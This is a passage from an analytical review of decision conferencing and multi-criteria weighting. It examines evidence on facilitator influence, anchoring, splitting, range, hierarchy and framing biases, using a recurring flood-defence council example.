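Most of the other public-sector cases come with much less detail. LSE's *Revolutionising decision-making in complex multi-stakeholder contexts* lists work for the European Medicines Agency, which revised its guidance template for drug assessors as a result, and for the UK's National Audit Office. Phillips also co-wrote the UK government's manual on multi-criteria analysis. The largest case is a €540 million NATO programme involving 26 nations. The admiral in charge called decision conferencing "the perfect tool, to take the politics out of the debate".

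The list shows that serious organisations found the method useful enough to adopt, but not that they decided better, since LSE doesn't compare them with similar organisations that used something else. LSE also had a stake in the answer, as it owned software that Catalyze marketed. The admiral's praise is ambiguous because much of the politics in such a debate is disagreement about values. A process could take the politics out either by resolving that disagreement or by making it harder to see.

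Adoption doesn't guarantee that anyone used the elicited weights. For example, LSE also lists advice to the UK environment department, whose animal health tool ended up with equal weights.

### What participants thought

The largest survey of real conferences is Chun's *The Effectiveness of a Facilitated Group Decision Support System (Decision Conferencing)* (1992). He sent 245 questionnaires to people who had attended 22 conferences in Britain and the United States, and 142 replied. They compared the conference with a similar conventional meeting on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant no difference.

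| Measure | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Useful learning experience | 5.96 |
| Adaptable, creative process | 5.70 |
| Everyone could contribute freely | 5.37 |
| Others affected accepted the decision | 5.16 |
| Clear who was accountable for each action | 4.88 |
| Agreed actions were carried out | 4.66 |

Conferences scored higher on everything Chun asked about, but their lead was smallest on whether anything happened afterwards. They also scored well on his two measures of "decision quality", for which he asked about the number of options and the number of criteria the group had considered. Considering more of them may help a group, but it isn't the same as making a better choice.

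There are several reasons to discount these ratings. Respondents had only their memories of conventional meetings to compare the conferences with, and people who had spent two days on a conference had some reason to think it worthwhile. Peterson chose five of the conferences from those he had run, picking the more successful ones, though Chun drew the others at random. Chun also thanks Phillips, who facilitated some of the rated conferences, for his intellectual contribution to the study.

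Wood (2004), in *A study of the perception of the impact of modeling*, examined the method's central claim, that building a model together produces shared understanding and commitment to action. She found no earlier empirical support for it. In her own survey and interviews from two cases, the links were more complicated. Shared understanding depended partly on whether people could follow the modelling, and commitment depended heavily on what managers did after the conference. At most, a conference seemed to offer constructive involvement, a case that was hard to attack, and confidence in the result. The last two are useful to an organisation whether or not the result is right, which is a problem if someone has steered it.

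### Comparisons with other kinds of meeting

Measuring whether a group decided well requires a task with a scorable result. Anson, Bostrom and Wynne (1995) used such a task in *An Experiment Assessing Group Support System and Facilitator Effects on Meeting Outcomes*. They gave 48 groups a facilitator, meeting-support software, both or neither. Each group designed a coordinated production strategy and then carried it out.

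Groups with a facilitator had better discussions and became more cohesive, while the software alone had neither effect. Using both tended to strengthen the benefits, but neither the facilitator nor the software had a significant effect on performance. The quality of the facilitator also made a difference.

The experiment had 48 groups across four conditions, so it could easily have missed a modest improvement in performance. It also tested facilitation and meeting software in general, not decision conferences, and its production task had a measurable result, unlike a choice between homes and habitat. Still, discussion clearly improved and performance in the same groups did not, which is a reason not to treat a good discussion as evidence of a good decision.

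*Navigating complex public issues* (Sarah Daitch and Jordi Honey-Rosés, University of Utah EDR Blog, 2020) describes a more recent experiment among people with a stake in the subject. In late 2018, 40 people attended a UN Development Programme workshop in Panama City on committees that monitor the environmental effects of mining. They included committee members from four Latin American countries, subject experts and donors. For one session, the researchers split them into two comparable groups. Each group had to list the challenges that such committees face and choose the two most important, which would be the focus for the rest of the workshop.

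One group had an unstructured discussion. The other had a more directive facilitator, worked partly in small groups, and used a prioritisation method that the facilitator imposed. Members of the second group were somewhat more satisfied, more confident that the group had picked the best ideas, and less likely to say that a few people had dominated. In both groups, men were more likely than women to say that women had participated a great deal.

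Because the three changes were made together, we can't tell which of them helped. With one group in each condition, a couple of talkative participants could account for much of the difference. The outcomes were also participants' opinions about the session. An imposed method might make people more confident in their priorities while changing those priorities, and we can't distinguish these effects from satisfaction scores.

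### Would another facilitator have reached the same result?

Facilitators are likely to differ. Chun reports how five of them divided 100 points among the stages of a decision by importance. Peterson gave 5 points to evaluating the options and 50 to implementation, while Stuart Wooler, a colleague of Phillips, gave 45 to evaluation and 20 to implementation. Some preferred a fixed sequence of activities under their own control, and others let the group decide what to do next.

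Participants' ratings also differed by facilitator. At ICL, 21 managers who had worked with Phillips gave an average rating of 5.76 for being able to contribute freely, compared with 4.75 among 24 who had worked with Peter Hall. Chun did not assign managers to facilitators at random, and Hall's groups were larger on average, so the facilitators may not explain the whole difference. But people who felt less able to speak probably wouldn't always end up with the same weights.

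The opening question can also affect what goes into a model. In another study in the Humphreys and Wisudha report, an interviewer asked 40 people living near a hazardous waste incinerator about waste disposal, using one of four prompts. People raised few issues and explored them little when they were asked vaguely for their views, or when they were given a fully specified problem with options, criteria and scores. They raised a wider range of issues when given a scenario, and explored issues in more depth when asked to think in terms of options and criteria. The report concludes that no interviewer can be completely impartial, because any question about a problem frames it.

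The same report draws on records of 47 real decision conferences, mostly from one electronics company and one food company. Those records can't settle the question, because each group worked on its problem only once, with one facilitator. The researchers also relied partly on meeting notes and interviews with the facilitators. They found, for instance, that groups under threat considered fewer options and criteria, but they treated this as a working hypothesis.

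Papamichail and colleagues came closer to a direct test by having four facilitators run the same scenario with comparable groups. The facilitators worked in different ways, and the resulting problem structures differed. As the flood case showed, a missing criterion can change which option ranks first. But different structures can still lead to the same recommendation. With only four facilitators, it is also hard to tell a facilitator's influence from ordinary differences between groups. To help separate the two, some later experiments have randomly assigned moderators.

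## How far do starting numbers move people's weights?

Starting numbers are easier to study than whole facilitators, which differ in many ways at once. Researchers can change "60, for instance" to "80, for instance", keep everything else the same, and see whether people's answers change. Psychologists call such a number an anchor and its pull on later answers anchoring.

Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2022), in *Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation*, recount a classic experiment in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of UN member states were African. People who got 10% guessed 25% on average, and people who got 65% guessed 45%, though the wheel obviously had nothing to do with the UN.

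Researchers disagree mostly about why anchors work, rather than whether they do. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the anchor, adjust towards more plausible values and stop too early. A rival explanation is that people first consider whether the anchor could be right, which brings to mind facts that fit it. In one experiment, people asked whether the average new car cost more or less than 40,000 marks named expensive brands more quickly than cheap ones. Those asked about 20,000 marks named cheap brands more quickly. But *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* found no evidence that people adjust from anchors in a single direction, and *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis, cites failures to replicate a key result behind the rival explanation.

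### Incoherence instead of error

In an estimation task, researchers can measure how far people's answers are from the truth. Tversky and Kahneman also gave one group five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and another group five seconds to estimate the same product in ascending order. The median answer was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320, so both groups were far too low, and the group that started with the small numbers was further off.

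A habitat weight has no true value to compare answers with, so researchers look for incoherence by giving comparable people different starting numbers. If the average answers differ, something irrelevant has affected them. Sun and colleagues point out that the usual check in midvalue splitting can't reveal this because, like the consistency ratio, it only compares a person's answers with each other.

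### Starting points for value functions

In 2025, Sun and colleagues tested anchoring in midvalue splitting with 320 people from six European countries. Participants imagined choosing between flats that differed only in rent, from €700 to €1,500 a month, and commuting distance, from 5 to 20 kilometres. They were asked to name the rent that was halfway in value between the two extremes, then do the same for distance.

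The researchers randomly assigned people to five groups. They first asked the high-anchor group which drop in rent they would accept a longer commute for, one from €1,500 to €1,340 or one from €1,340 to €700. They repeated the question with €1,180 in place of €1,340, then asked people for their own halfway rent. The low-anchor group considered €860 and then €1,020. Two counter-anchor groups considered one low and one high number, in opposite orders. The fifth group gave a halfway rent without seeing any suggested numbers.

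In the results below, 0 is the lowest rent or distance in the range and 1 is the highest.

| Rents suggested | Halfway rent | Halfway distance | Overall value of a third flat | People for whom that flat ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €860, then €1,020 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 37 of 73 |
| None | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 37 of 60 |
| €860, then €1,340 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 36 of 58 |
| €1,340, then €860 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 42 of 61 |
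| €1,340, then €1,180 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 56 of 68 |

For someone using the full range of rents, 0.42 corresponds to €1,036 and 0.49 to €1,092. The gap between the low and high groups was 0.59 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect by convention. For commuting distance, the gap was 0.42 standard deviations, and the test across all five groups narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.053).

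Nearly all of this movement came from the high anchors. People who saw no number answered 0.43 for rent, almost the same as the low-anchor group. One likely reason is that the low group's last suggestion, €1,020, is 0.40 on this scale, close to what people would have said anyway, while the high group's, €1,180, is 0.60. An anchor near the group's own view does little harm, but a facilitator can't know that view in advance.

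The last two columns show the effect on a decision. The researchers had arranged for rent and commute to each have a weight of 0.5 for everyone, so the flat with the lowest rent and longest commute and the one with the highest rent and shortest commute both scored 0.5. Participants had also adjusted a third flat, with an intermediate rent and commute, until it seemed as good as the other two, so it should have scored 0.5 as well. But a higher halfway point raises the score of every intermediate rent. The model ranked the third flat first for 82% of people after high anchors, compared with 51% after low anchors.

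In the flood case, where more protected homes are better, a low starting number would help the intermediate option. Suppose that opening with 200 homes instead of 800 moved the council's halfway point from 500 to 430, the same 7% of the range. With straight lines between the points, the break-even for habitat would fall from 72.5 points to about 67. A council that gives habitat 70 points would then build the wetland instead of the wall, even though no one had discussed weights.

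Sun and colleagues conclude that removing the anchor and adding a counter-anchor both reduce the bias. The case for removing the anchor is stronger. With counter-anchors, the halfway rents of 0.45 and 0.46 fell between those of the low and high groups, but they were further from the anchor-free answer than the low-anchor group's was. The two suggestions, about 0.2 and 0.8, were equally far from the middle of the range, but people's own answers were below the middle, so a balanced pair could still pull them upwards. The differences among the three remedies weren't statistically significant, but with about 60 people in each group, that is only weak evidence that they work equally well.

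Even the group given no anchor gave the third flat 0.54, significantly above 0.5, so removing the anchor removes only one source of incoherence. The task is also hard. Eighty-four people completed the questionnaire but gave answers outside the permitted range or the same answer for all three midvalue points. The researchers excluded them, but a facilitator could not exclude a fifth of the council for giving similar answers.

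### The reference criterion as an anchor

People can anchor even when nobody suggests a number. In the tradeoff procedure, they adjust one criterion from its worst level until two plans seem equally good. If they stop too early, they give that criterion too much weight. For example, a council that would need 700 protected homes to make up for 50 hectares of habitat might stop at 650, which cuts habitat's weight from 0.70 to 0.65 times that of homes. *Cognitive Biases and Mitigation Strategies within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, 2026) describes the criterion that people keep adjusting as a possible implicit anchor.

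The procedure normally uses the most important criterion as the reference for all the others. It can also use the least important one, so that people adjust the more important criteria, and the errors should then go in the opposite direction. With three criteria, the middle one should get too little weight when the most important criterion is the reference, and too much when the least important one is.

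Sun and colleagues tested this prediction in 2026 with 336 people and three criteria for a flat: rent, commuting distance and distance to the shops. Each person answered three tradeoff questions. The researchers calculated one set of weights from the two questions that used the most important criterion, a second from the two that used the least important, and a third from all three questions with the best-worst tradeoff method that Liang and colleagues had proposed.

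| Reference criterion | Weight of most important | Weight of middle | Weight of least important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important | 0.592 | 0.272 | 0.135 |
| Least important | 0.553 | 0.331 | 0.116 |
| Both, combined | 0.581 | 0.299 | 0.116 |

The weights moved as predicted. To see whether the shift affected choices, the researchers generated 100 sets of five flats and ranked them with each person's weights. The rankings from the two single-reference versions had an average correlation of 0.69, which means they differed on about 1.5 of the ten pairs of flats per set.

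Shifts of this size could change the council's choice. Suppose it used habitat, its least important criterion, as the reference and got the earlier weights of 0.408 for homes, 0.306 for cost and 0.286 for habitat. The wall would win by 0.01. If it used homes as the reference instead, shifts as large as those in the experiment would make the weights 0.448, 0.247 and 0.305, and the wetland would win by slightly less than 0.01. Few councillors would think to ask the facilitator why the same criterion appeared in every question.

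### Does combining the two directions remove the bias?

Sun and colleagues take it as evidence of reduced anchoring that the combined method's weights fall between the other two sets. But they calculated all three sets from the same three answers, and a compromise between two sets will tend to fall between them whether or not it reduces anchoring.

The study's own example, participant 64, makes this easy to check. This person's answers implied that rent counted 2.4 times as much as commuting, commuting twice as much as distance to the shops, and rent 4 times as much as distance to the shops. The first two ratios multiply to 4.8, so the answers conflict. The best-worst tradeoff changes all three ratios by the same amount, $\xi$, choosing the smallest amount that makes them agree:

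$$(2.4-\xi)(2-\xi) = 4+\xi$$

The solution is $\xi \approx 0.15$. Rent now counts 2.25 times as much as commuting, between the participant's direct answer of 2.4 and the 4 / 2 = 2 implied by the other two answers. Commuting gets a weight of 0.264, between the 0.250 it gets with rent as the reference and the 0.286 it gets with distance to the shops as the reference.

With three criteria, this happens whatever the person answers, so even random ratios would show the same "improvement". If the first two ratios multiply to more than the third, the method lowers them and raises the third. If they multiply to less, it does the reverse. Either way, the middle criterion's weight ends up between the two inputs. The least important criterion always gets exactly the weight it had when it was the reference, which is why 0.116 appears twice in the results.

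The method may still be useful. If the two directions produce opposite errors of about the same size, averaging their results is sensible. But the experiment had no anchor-free condition, so nobody knows whether the errors are similar in size or whether one direction was nearly right. A better test would be to have people choose between new pairs of flats and see which weights best predict their choices. The full method also shows people where their answers conflict and lets them revise. The experiment left out this step, which may be the method's most useful feature.

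### Anchors inside the standard methods

SMART and swing weighting also have starting numbers. SMART gives 10 points to the criterion at the bottom of the list, and swing weighting gives 100 to the one at the top. Rezaei and colleagues had 146 students in Tehran use these two methods and the best-worst method, in random order, to weight four criteria for choosing between a bus, a rapid-transit bus, a taxi and the metro.

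About 55% of students gave scores below 50 with SMART, compared with 17% with swing weighting. Lower scores don't necessarily mean different weights, since scores of 10, 20 and 40 give the same weights as 25, 50 and 100. But the weights differed too. Among the 108 students who named the same most and least important criteria under both methods, the most important criterion had an average weight of 0.420 with SMART and 0.362 with swing weighting, while the least important had 0.068 with SMART and 0.128 with swing weighting. In swing weighting, people seem to stay too close to 100 as they work down the list, which makes the weights more equal.

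The best-worst method gave the most unequal weights. Among the 84 students whose top and bottom criteria matched across all three methods, the top criterion's average weight was 0.555 with best-worst, 0.425 with SMART and 0.367 with swing weighting. Rezaei and colleagues consider the best-worst weights less biased because they believe that SMART and swing weighting, which each use a single anchor, make weights too equal. Their best evidence is an earlier experiment by Rezaei with known true values, in which both single-anchor methods overestimated the smallest item and underestimated the largest.

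That is a reason to expect the right weights to be more unequal than those either method produces, but it doesn't show by how much. The best-worst method might overshoot, as the Tehran paper acknowledges, and its different response scale, from 1 to 9, could account for some of the difference. Without an independent benchmark, almost any result could look like debiasing. Using two opposite anchors counted as a success in the tradeoff experiment because the weights fell between those of the single-anchor versions, but in Tehran because they fell outside that range.

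Some software starts from a complete proposed solution instead of a number. Buchanan and Corner compared two methods in *The effects of anchoring in interactive multiple criteria decision making solution methods* (1997), using a production-scheduling problem with three objectives. The Zionts and Wallenius method shows people a starting solution and lets them choose directions of improvement until they no longer want to move. The other method lets them search freely with no fixed start. Buchanan and Corner measured how far people moved from where they began, and found anchoring in the first method and no significant anchoring in the second. A language model that fills in a full set of weights for a person to review, as CritLens does, is much closer to the first method.

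### Warnings, incentives and changes to the questions

A facilitator could keep the example and warn people not to let it influence them. But Sun and colleagues report that interventions aimed at how people think, such as warnings, training and rewards for accuracy, have often had limited effects, and that changes to the task have worked more consistently. They have an interest in that conclusion because they were testing a change to the task, but there are other good reasons to doubt that interventions aimed at how people think would help much with weights.

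Paying people for accuracy reduced anchoring in an experiment by Epley and Gilovich when people had generated the anchor themselves. But a habitat weight has no correct value, so nobody can pay a councillor for accuracy. Practice helped in repeated forecasting tasks, but a council makes this choice once. Expertise gives some protection, though legal professionals have given different sentences depending on the roll of a die.

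Another remedy, "consider the opposite", is to ask people why the anchor might be wrong. This reduced anchoring in two experiments by Mussweiler and colleagues. A facilitator could easily add it by asking both "Why might 60 be too low?" and "Why might it be too high?" Asking only the first question would steer the group. Counter-anchors build the same idea into the task, but they also have drawbacks. People may overcorrect if the numbers are implausible, and going through every question from both ends is tiring.

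Rezaei and colleagues also list group decision-making as a remedy, because different members bring different anchors. A group can lose this advantage if everyone gets the same anchor from a facilitator's example, the first councillor to speak, or a number in a summary written by a person or a language model.

### "For instance, 60 points"

Suppose that if nobody had suggested a number, the councillors would have given habitat 75 points and the wetland would have narrowly won. If the facilitator says "for instance, 60 points" and the council settles on 70, the wall wins instead.

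That requires the example to move the council's answer by 5 points, a third of the 15-point gap between them. The effect in the rent experiment was about that strong when measured against the last rent the high-anchor group had considered. That rent was 0.17 above the anchor-free answer, and the group's own answer was 0.06 above it. Measured against the first rent, the effect was only about a sixth of the gap. For the council, a sixth would mean a habitat weight of 72.5 points, an exact tie. These fractions are a rough guide at best, because the participants were individuals answering online about imaginary flats, and no one has shown that a council's points for habitat behave the same way. Still, the example doesn't need an unusually large effect to change what the town builds.

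The evidence favours giving no example. The facilitator can describe the two swings, say that protecting 1,000 homes counts as 100 points, and have each councillor write down a number for habitat before anyone speaks. The 100 may still act as an anchor, so the facilitator should follow up with a tradeoff question that leaves the number blank, such as "How many protected homes would be worth as much as 50 hectares?" Asking whether 50 hectares are worth more than 725 homes finds the break-even point faster, but it should come later because it suggests a number.

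If the councillors are confused without an example, the facilitator could use one from another decision, such as buying a car. This is probably safer, but the example's numbers could still influence their weights. In one experiment, people forecast higher sales for a phone called P97 than for one called P17.

Two example numbers can favour one option even when they sound balanced. The midpoint of "Some people might say 60 and others 80" is 70, where the wall wins, while the midpoint of "60 and 90" is 75, where the wetland wins. A facilitator who knows the break-even could choose a pair to favour one option, and one who doesn't could do so by accident. An AI facilitator that used the same pair every time would push every group in the same direction. If it has to give examples, it could draw them at random for each councillor from a wide range stated in advance, and keep a record. The examples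 would then be less likely to favour one option systematically, and records from many sessions would show how much they shift people's weights.

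## How far do the wording, layout and order of questions move the weights?

A facilitator who never suggests a number still has to decide how to list, group and word the criteria, and in what order to ask about them. Councillors are less likely to object to these choices than to a suggestion such as "for instance, 60 points", but some of these choices can move the weights enough to reverse a close decision.

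### Splitting a criterion into parts

Suppose the council rates habitat as a single item and gives it 65 points, with cost at 75 and homes at 100 as before. The wall wins by 150 points to 142.5. Now suppose another facilitator splits habitat into two items, breeding ground for birds and wet meadow for plants. The wetland reaches the best level on both. The councillors give the breeding ground 45 points and the wet meadow 40, so habitat now has 85 points and the wetland wins by 162.5 to 150.

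These answers are invented, but they show a well-known pattern called the splitting bias. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked people to weight three objectives, described with three, four, five or six attributes in total. People gave significantly more weight to the parts described in more detail, under several weighting methods. The effect was somewhat smaller when the researchers derived weights from judgments of whole options. They attribute the bias to details on the page coming to mind more easily.

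Pöyhönen (1998) offers a more mechanical explanation in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*. People tend to answer in evenly spaced round numbers, such as 70, 80, 90 and 100, which show how they rank the criteria but little else. If habitat is split into parts and each part gets the next round number down, rather than a share of the points habitat would have received as a whole, habitat's total grows. Cost and homes then get less weight, because the points are converted into weights that add up to 1.

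People vary a good deal in how they respond when an objective is split into parts. In one experiment that Pöyhönen reports, an objective's average weight rose from about 0.5 to 0.64 when people weighted its four parts alongside the other objective's two. But one of those participants gave the objective nearly the same weight both ways, 0.77 as a whole and 0.79 in parts. Pöyhönen, Vrolijk and Hämäläinen (2001), in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, found that dividing an attribute can lower its weight as well as raise it. A facilitator who split habitat to help the wetland would probably succeed with a large group, but couldn't count on shifting any particular councillor's weights.

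Training helps some people more than others. *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis* (Hämäläinen and Alaja, 2008) tested instruction and training in a real case about regulating a lake and river system. Most students avoided the bias. Nearly all the local residents showed it, and the total weight they gave grew in proportion to the number of parts. This is discouraging because residents are the people whose weights a council would want. Some students seem to have treated the task as a calculation exercise, so their success may not carry over to a real decision.

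### Correcting the weights afterwards

Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, tried to remove the distortion with a model. They assumed that people anchor on an equal split of the weight among the items in front of them. A simple formula for this idea is

$$w_i = \frac{\alpha}{n} + (1-\alpha)\,u_i \quad\text{so that}\quad u_i = \frac{w_i - \alpha/n}{1-\alpha}$$

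Here $w_i$ is the weight a person gives, $u_i$ is the weight they would give without the pull, $n$ is the number of items on the list, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the pull, from 0 to 1.

In the flood example, habitat has a weight of 65/240 = 0.271 when listed as one item of three, and 85/260 = 0.327 when split into two items of four. A one-third pull toward an equal split reconciles the two answers. For the single item, the corrected weight is (0.271 − 0.111) / 0.667 = 0.24. For the pair, which gets two of the four equal shares, it is (0.327 − 0.167) / 0.667 = 0.24. The same correction to the other weights from the three-item list gives 0.30 for cost and 0.46 for homes, and the wall wins by 0.65 to 0.57.

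Jacobi and Hobbs had electric utility employees each give two sets of weights, one from a flat list and one from a grouped list, and the results supported their hypothesis. A facilitator should still hesitate to apply such a correction in a live meeting. Here a single value of $\alpha$ was chosen to fit two answers, so it is bound to reconcile them, and it widens the wall's lead from 0.03 to 0.08. If the councillors did not start from an equal split, the correction would introduce a distortion that they would struggle to spot.

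Pöyhönen suggests a simpler approach, in which the facilitator asks about the criterion both as a whole and in parts, shows people the inconsistency in their answers, and has them explain which answer they mean. Hämäläinen and Alaja discuss preventing the problem by balancing the list of objectives so that none is much more detailed than the others.

### Grouping the criteria

When the list of criteria is long, facilitators usually put them under broad headings. The group divides the weight among the headings, then divides each heading's share among the criteria below it. Adding detail under a heading then has the opposite effect, because a criterion gets more of its heading's weight when it shares the heading with fewer others.

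Suppose habitat is the only criterion under "environment", while cost and homes share the heading "social and economic". If the council splits the weight equally between the headings, habitat gets 0.50, homes about 0.29 and cost about 0.21. The wetland then wins by 0.72 to 0.43. This happens without anyone arguing for habitat, and an equal split between the headings sounds fair.

Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, call this the asymmetry bias. They collected 230 sets of weights from 61 published environmental and energy cases in 25 countries. Of these sets, 103 came from lopsided hierarchies. In 71% of the 103, criteria in the smallest branch had a higher average weight than criteria in the largest. In about a third, the difference in weights roughly matched the difference in branch size, as expected if people gave both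 branches about the same total.

This may not be an error, because analysts may divide an objective into many parts when it is hard to measure rather than important, and each part should then have a low weight. Without the participants' true weights, one can't tell whether the low weights are errors. But the layout clearly affects the results. In 20 sets of weights, the criterion with the highest weight was not under the heading with the highest weight, and in 17 of those 20 it was in the smallest branch.

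Marttunen and colleagues recommend checking across branches, for instance by asking the council directly how 50 hectares compare with 1,000 homes. They also suggest trying to simplify any list of more than 15 criteria. Some analysts hide the detailed criteria until people have weighted the headings, so that a long sub-list can't make its heading look more important. Marttunen and colleagues prefer the opposite order, because people understand the ranges better when they start with the detailed criteria.

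### Changing the range

Doubling the top of the habitat scale, as in the earlier example, should double habitat's points. In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) varied ranges this way and found that people adjusted their weights less than the theory requires under both methods tested. The error was smaller when the researchers derived weights by regression than when people stated ratios directly. Letting people rely on a range they had intuitively in mind did no better.

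This may also help explain splitting. When habitat is split into parts, each part covers less of what is at stake, so it should get fewer points than the whole. People who don't lower the points enough will give the parts too many in total.

A facilitator can trigger the range problem by drawing each range from the best and worst options under consideration, as many analysts do, rather than from the best and worst conceivable outcomes. For the council, the ranges would then be £12 million to £15 million, 400 to 900 homes, and 0 to 50 hectares of habitat. Councillors who gave cost, homes and habitat 75, 100 and 70 points on the original ranges should now give them 22.5, 50 and 70, and the wall should still win narrowly, by 72.5 to 70. If they repeat their old numbers, it wins by 175 to 70.

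Marttunen and colleagues describe a wind farm case in which something similar may have happened. One stakeholder's weights made a one-unit change in public acceptance, on a ten-point scale, seven times as important as a €117 million difference in investment costs. The stakeholder might have meant that, but the analysts had elicited importance with a card-based method, and the stakeholder may never have considered that specific comparison.

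Stating the range in every question reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. The facilitator should also settle the ranges before asking for weights. If a new option changes a range, the group has to answer the weighting questions again, because keeping the old weights can change the ranking, as *Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making* warns.

### Are people drawn towards equal weights?

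Laboratory and field results seem to differ on this. In *Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision‐making*, Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2022) had 146 university students weight criteria for choosing a form of public transport. The analytic hierarchy process and the best-worst method produced less equalising than SMART, swing weighting and point allocation, in which people divide a fixed total among the criteria. Grouping the criteria reduced equalising under all five methods. The task and the number of students match those in the team's anchoring study in Tehran, so the two papers probably describe the same people and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

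Marttunen and colleagues found no evidence of this equalising bias. In ten real cases with two to four main objectives and 96 sets of weights, the lowest weight averaged 0.15 and the highest 0.43, and only 5% of the sets were close to equal. They also checked 12 cases whose main headings were economic, social and environmental, where giving each a third would have been an easy answer. The lowest weight was more than three-quarters of the highest in only 5 of 55 sets.

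That conclusion is too strong if equalising means pulling the weights only part of the way towards equality. The test can detect weights that are nearly equal, but not weights that are closer together than they should be. For example, if someone's lowest and highest weights across three objectives would otherwise be 0.06 and 0.48, a pull of one-third under the simple formula above would change them to 0.15 and 0.43, the averages in the field data.

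Other differences could also make field weights less equal:

- Real stakeholders often represent organisations with a mission, and they have reasons to put one objective far ahead of another. Students who don't care about the choice have little reason to depart from even numbers.
- Nearly all the field cases for which the method was clear grouped their criteria, and 20 of the 61 used the analytic hierarchy process. Rezaei and colleagues found less equalising under both conditions.
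- Some analysts questioned people about their answers or let them revise after discussion, which most experiments leave out.

Averaging complicates the comparison further because average weights tend to approach equality even when individual weights don't, as Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998) showed in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*. If three councillors each give a different criterion 0.6 and the other two 0.2 each, the averages are all one-third. Researchers who report only averages could mistake this for a bias, and a facilitator could mistake a divided council for one whose members care about all three criteria equally.

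So people with real stakes don't simply divide the weight evenly, but they may well still lean somewhat towards equal weights. This could matter to the council, since exactly equal weights favour the wetland. Grouping the criteria is an awkward remedy because it risks introducing the asymmetry bias. Asking the council to justify near-equal weights is safer, provided the facilitator also asks it to justify very unequal ones.

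### Gains, losses and verbal scales

In *How to Influence the Results of MCDM?*, Melnik-Leroy and Dzemyda (2021) tested whether wording alone could change the winner of a multi-criteria decision. They recruited people in Lithuania, mostly from Facebook groups about COVID-19, to help choose a policy against a second wave. Participants weighted six criteria with the analytic hierarchy process. For one group, two of the criteria were the proportion of hospital beds occupied by COVID-19 patients and the proportion of doctors infected. The other group read instead about beds still available and doctors who had avoided infection. The other four criteria were worded the same for both groups.

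After the researchers excluded inconsistent or inattentive answers, 102 people remained in the loss group and 96 in the gain group. Their combined judgments gave these weights:

| Criterion | Loss wording | Gain wording |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital beds (reworded) | 0.300 | 0.197 |
| Doctors (reworded) | 0.223 | 0.193 |
| Local outbreaks | 0.163 | 0.203 |
| PCR tests | 0.160 | 0.185 |
| Imported cases | 0.107 | 0.162 |
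| Protective equipment | 0.048 | 0.059 |

Beds ranked first under the loss wording and second, behind local outbreaks, under the gain wording. When the researchers applied each group's weights to the same scores for three policies, a different policy came first in each group. The two groups did not differ significantly when comparing criteria whose wording stayed the same, so they probably didn't differ much to begin with.

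Melnik-Leroy and Dzemyda attribute the result to loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. That is plausible, but the weight for doctors rose much less than the weight for beds. The questions in this method don't state ranges, and some participants may have read "beds already occupied" as a sign of how bad the epidemic was, not of how much capacity was left. If so, the two wordings didn't mean quite the same thing to them. Under either explanation, the facilitator has the same practical problem, which is that the wording changed the weights.

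In the flood case, "homes protected" could be reworded as "homes left to flood". With cost and habitat at 75 points each, the wetland wins as long as homes get fewer than 105. If the new wording raised homes from 100 points to 106, the wall would win. In the experiment, beds went from about the same weight as local outbreaks to 1.8 times as much, so a 6% change is a modest assumption.

Melnik-Leroy and Dzemyda cite an experiment in which warnings reduced or eliminated framing effects, although people who weren't very involved needed a strong warning. They didn't test warnings on weights. A facilitator could also put both descriptions in the question: "The wall protects 900 of the 1,000 homes and leaves 100 to flood." This stops the facilitator from choosing one side of the description, but it doesn't guarantee a neutral answer.

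The words on the answer scale matter too. Pöyhönen reports an experiment that compared Saaty's scale, where "strongly more important" meant a ratio of 5, with a "balanced" scale, where it meant 2.33. People chose the phrase about equally often, 22% of the time on Saaty's scale and 18% on the balanced one, so they were responding to the words more than to the numbers. Suppose the council puts homes one step above "equally important" compared with habitat. That step is a ratio of 2 on Saaty's scale, which gives habitat 50 points, and 1.22 on the balanced scale, which gives it 82. With cost still at 75, the wall ranks first on Saaty's scale and the wetland ranks first on the balanced one. Showing people the numerical ratio and asking whether they agree with it would reveal the difference.

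### How small errors add up

An error that is harmless in one answer can matter if it is repeated in every later answer. Lahtinen, Hämäläinen and Jenytin (2020), in *On preference elicitation processes which mitigate the accumulation of biases*, warn that such errors may accumulate in favour of one option, and develop ways to make them cancel out.

In the Even Swaps method, the group makes two options equal on one criterion after another, each time offsetting the change by adjusting a "measuring stick" criterion. People tend to give the measuring stick too much weight.

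Suppose the council really values cost, homes and habitat at 75, 100 and 70 points, so the wall should win narrowly. The facilitator uses habitat as the measuring stick and asks two questions:

1. How many hectares would you give up to make the wetland £3 million cheaper, like the wall? The accurate answer is 16.1.
2. How many would you give up for the wetland to protect another 500 homes, like the wall? The accurate answer is 35.7.

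The total is 51.8 hectares, more than the wetland's 50, so the wall wins. Suppose the councillors overvalue each hectare by 5%. They then offer 15.3 and 34.0 hectares, a total of 49.3, and the wetland wins. If only one of the two offers had been too low, the wall would still have won. If the council measured in homes instead, it would give up homes for the lower cost and ask for homes in return for the lost habitat. The two errors would then have opposite effects on the result, and the wall would still win.

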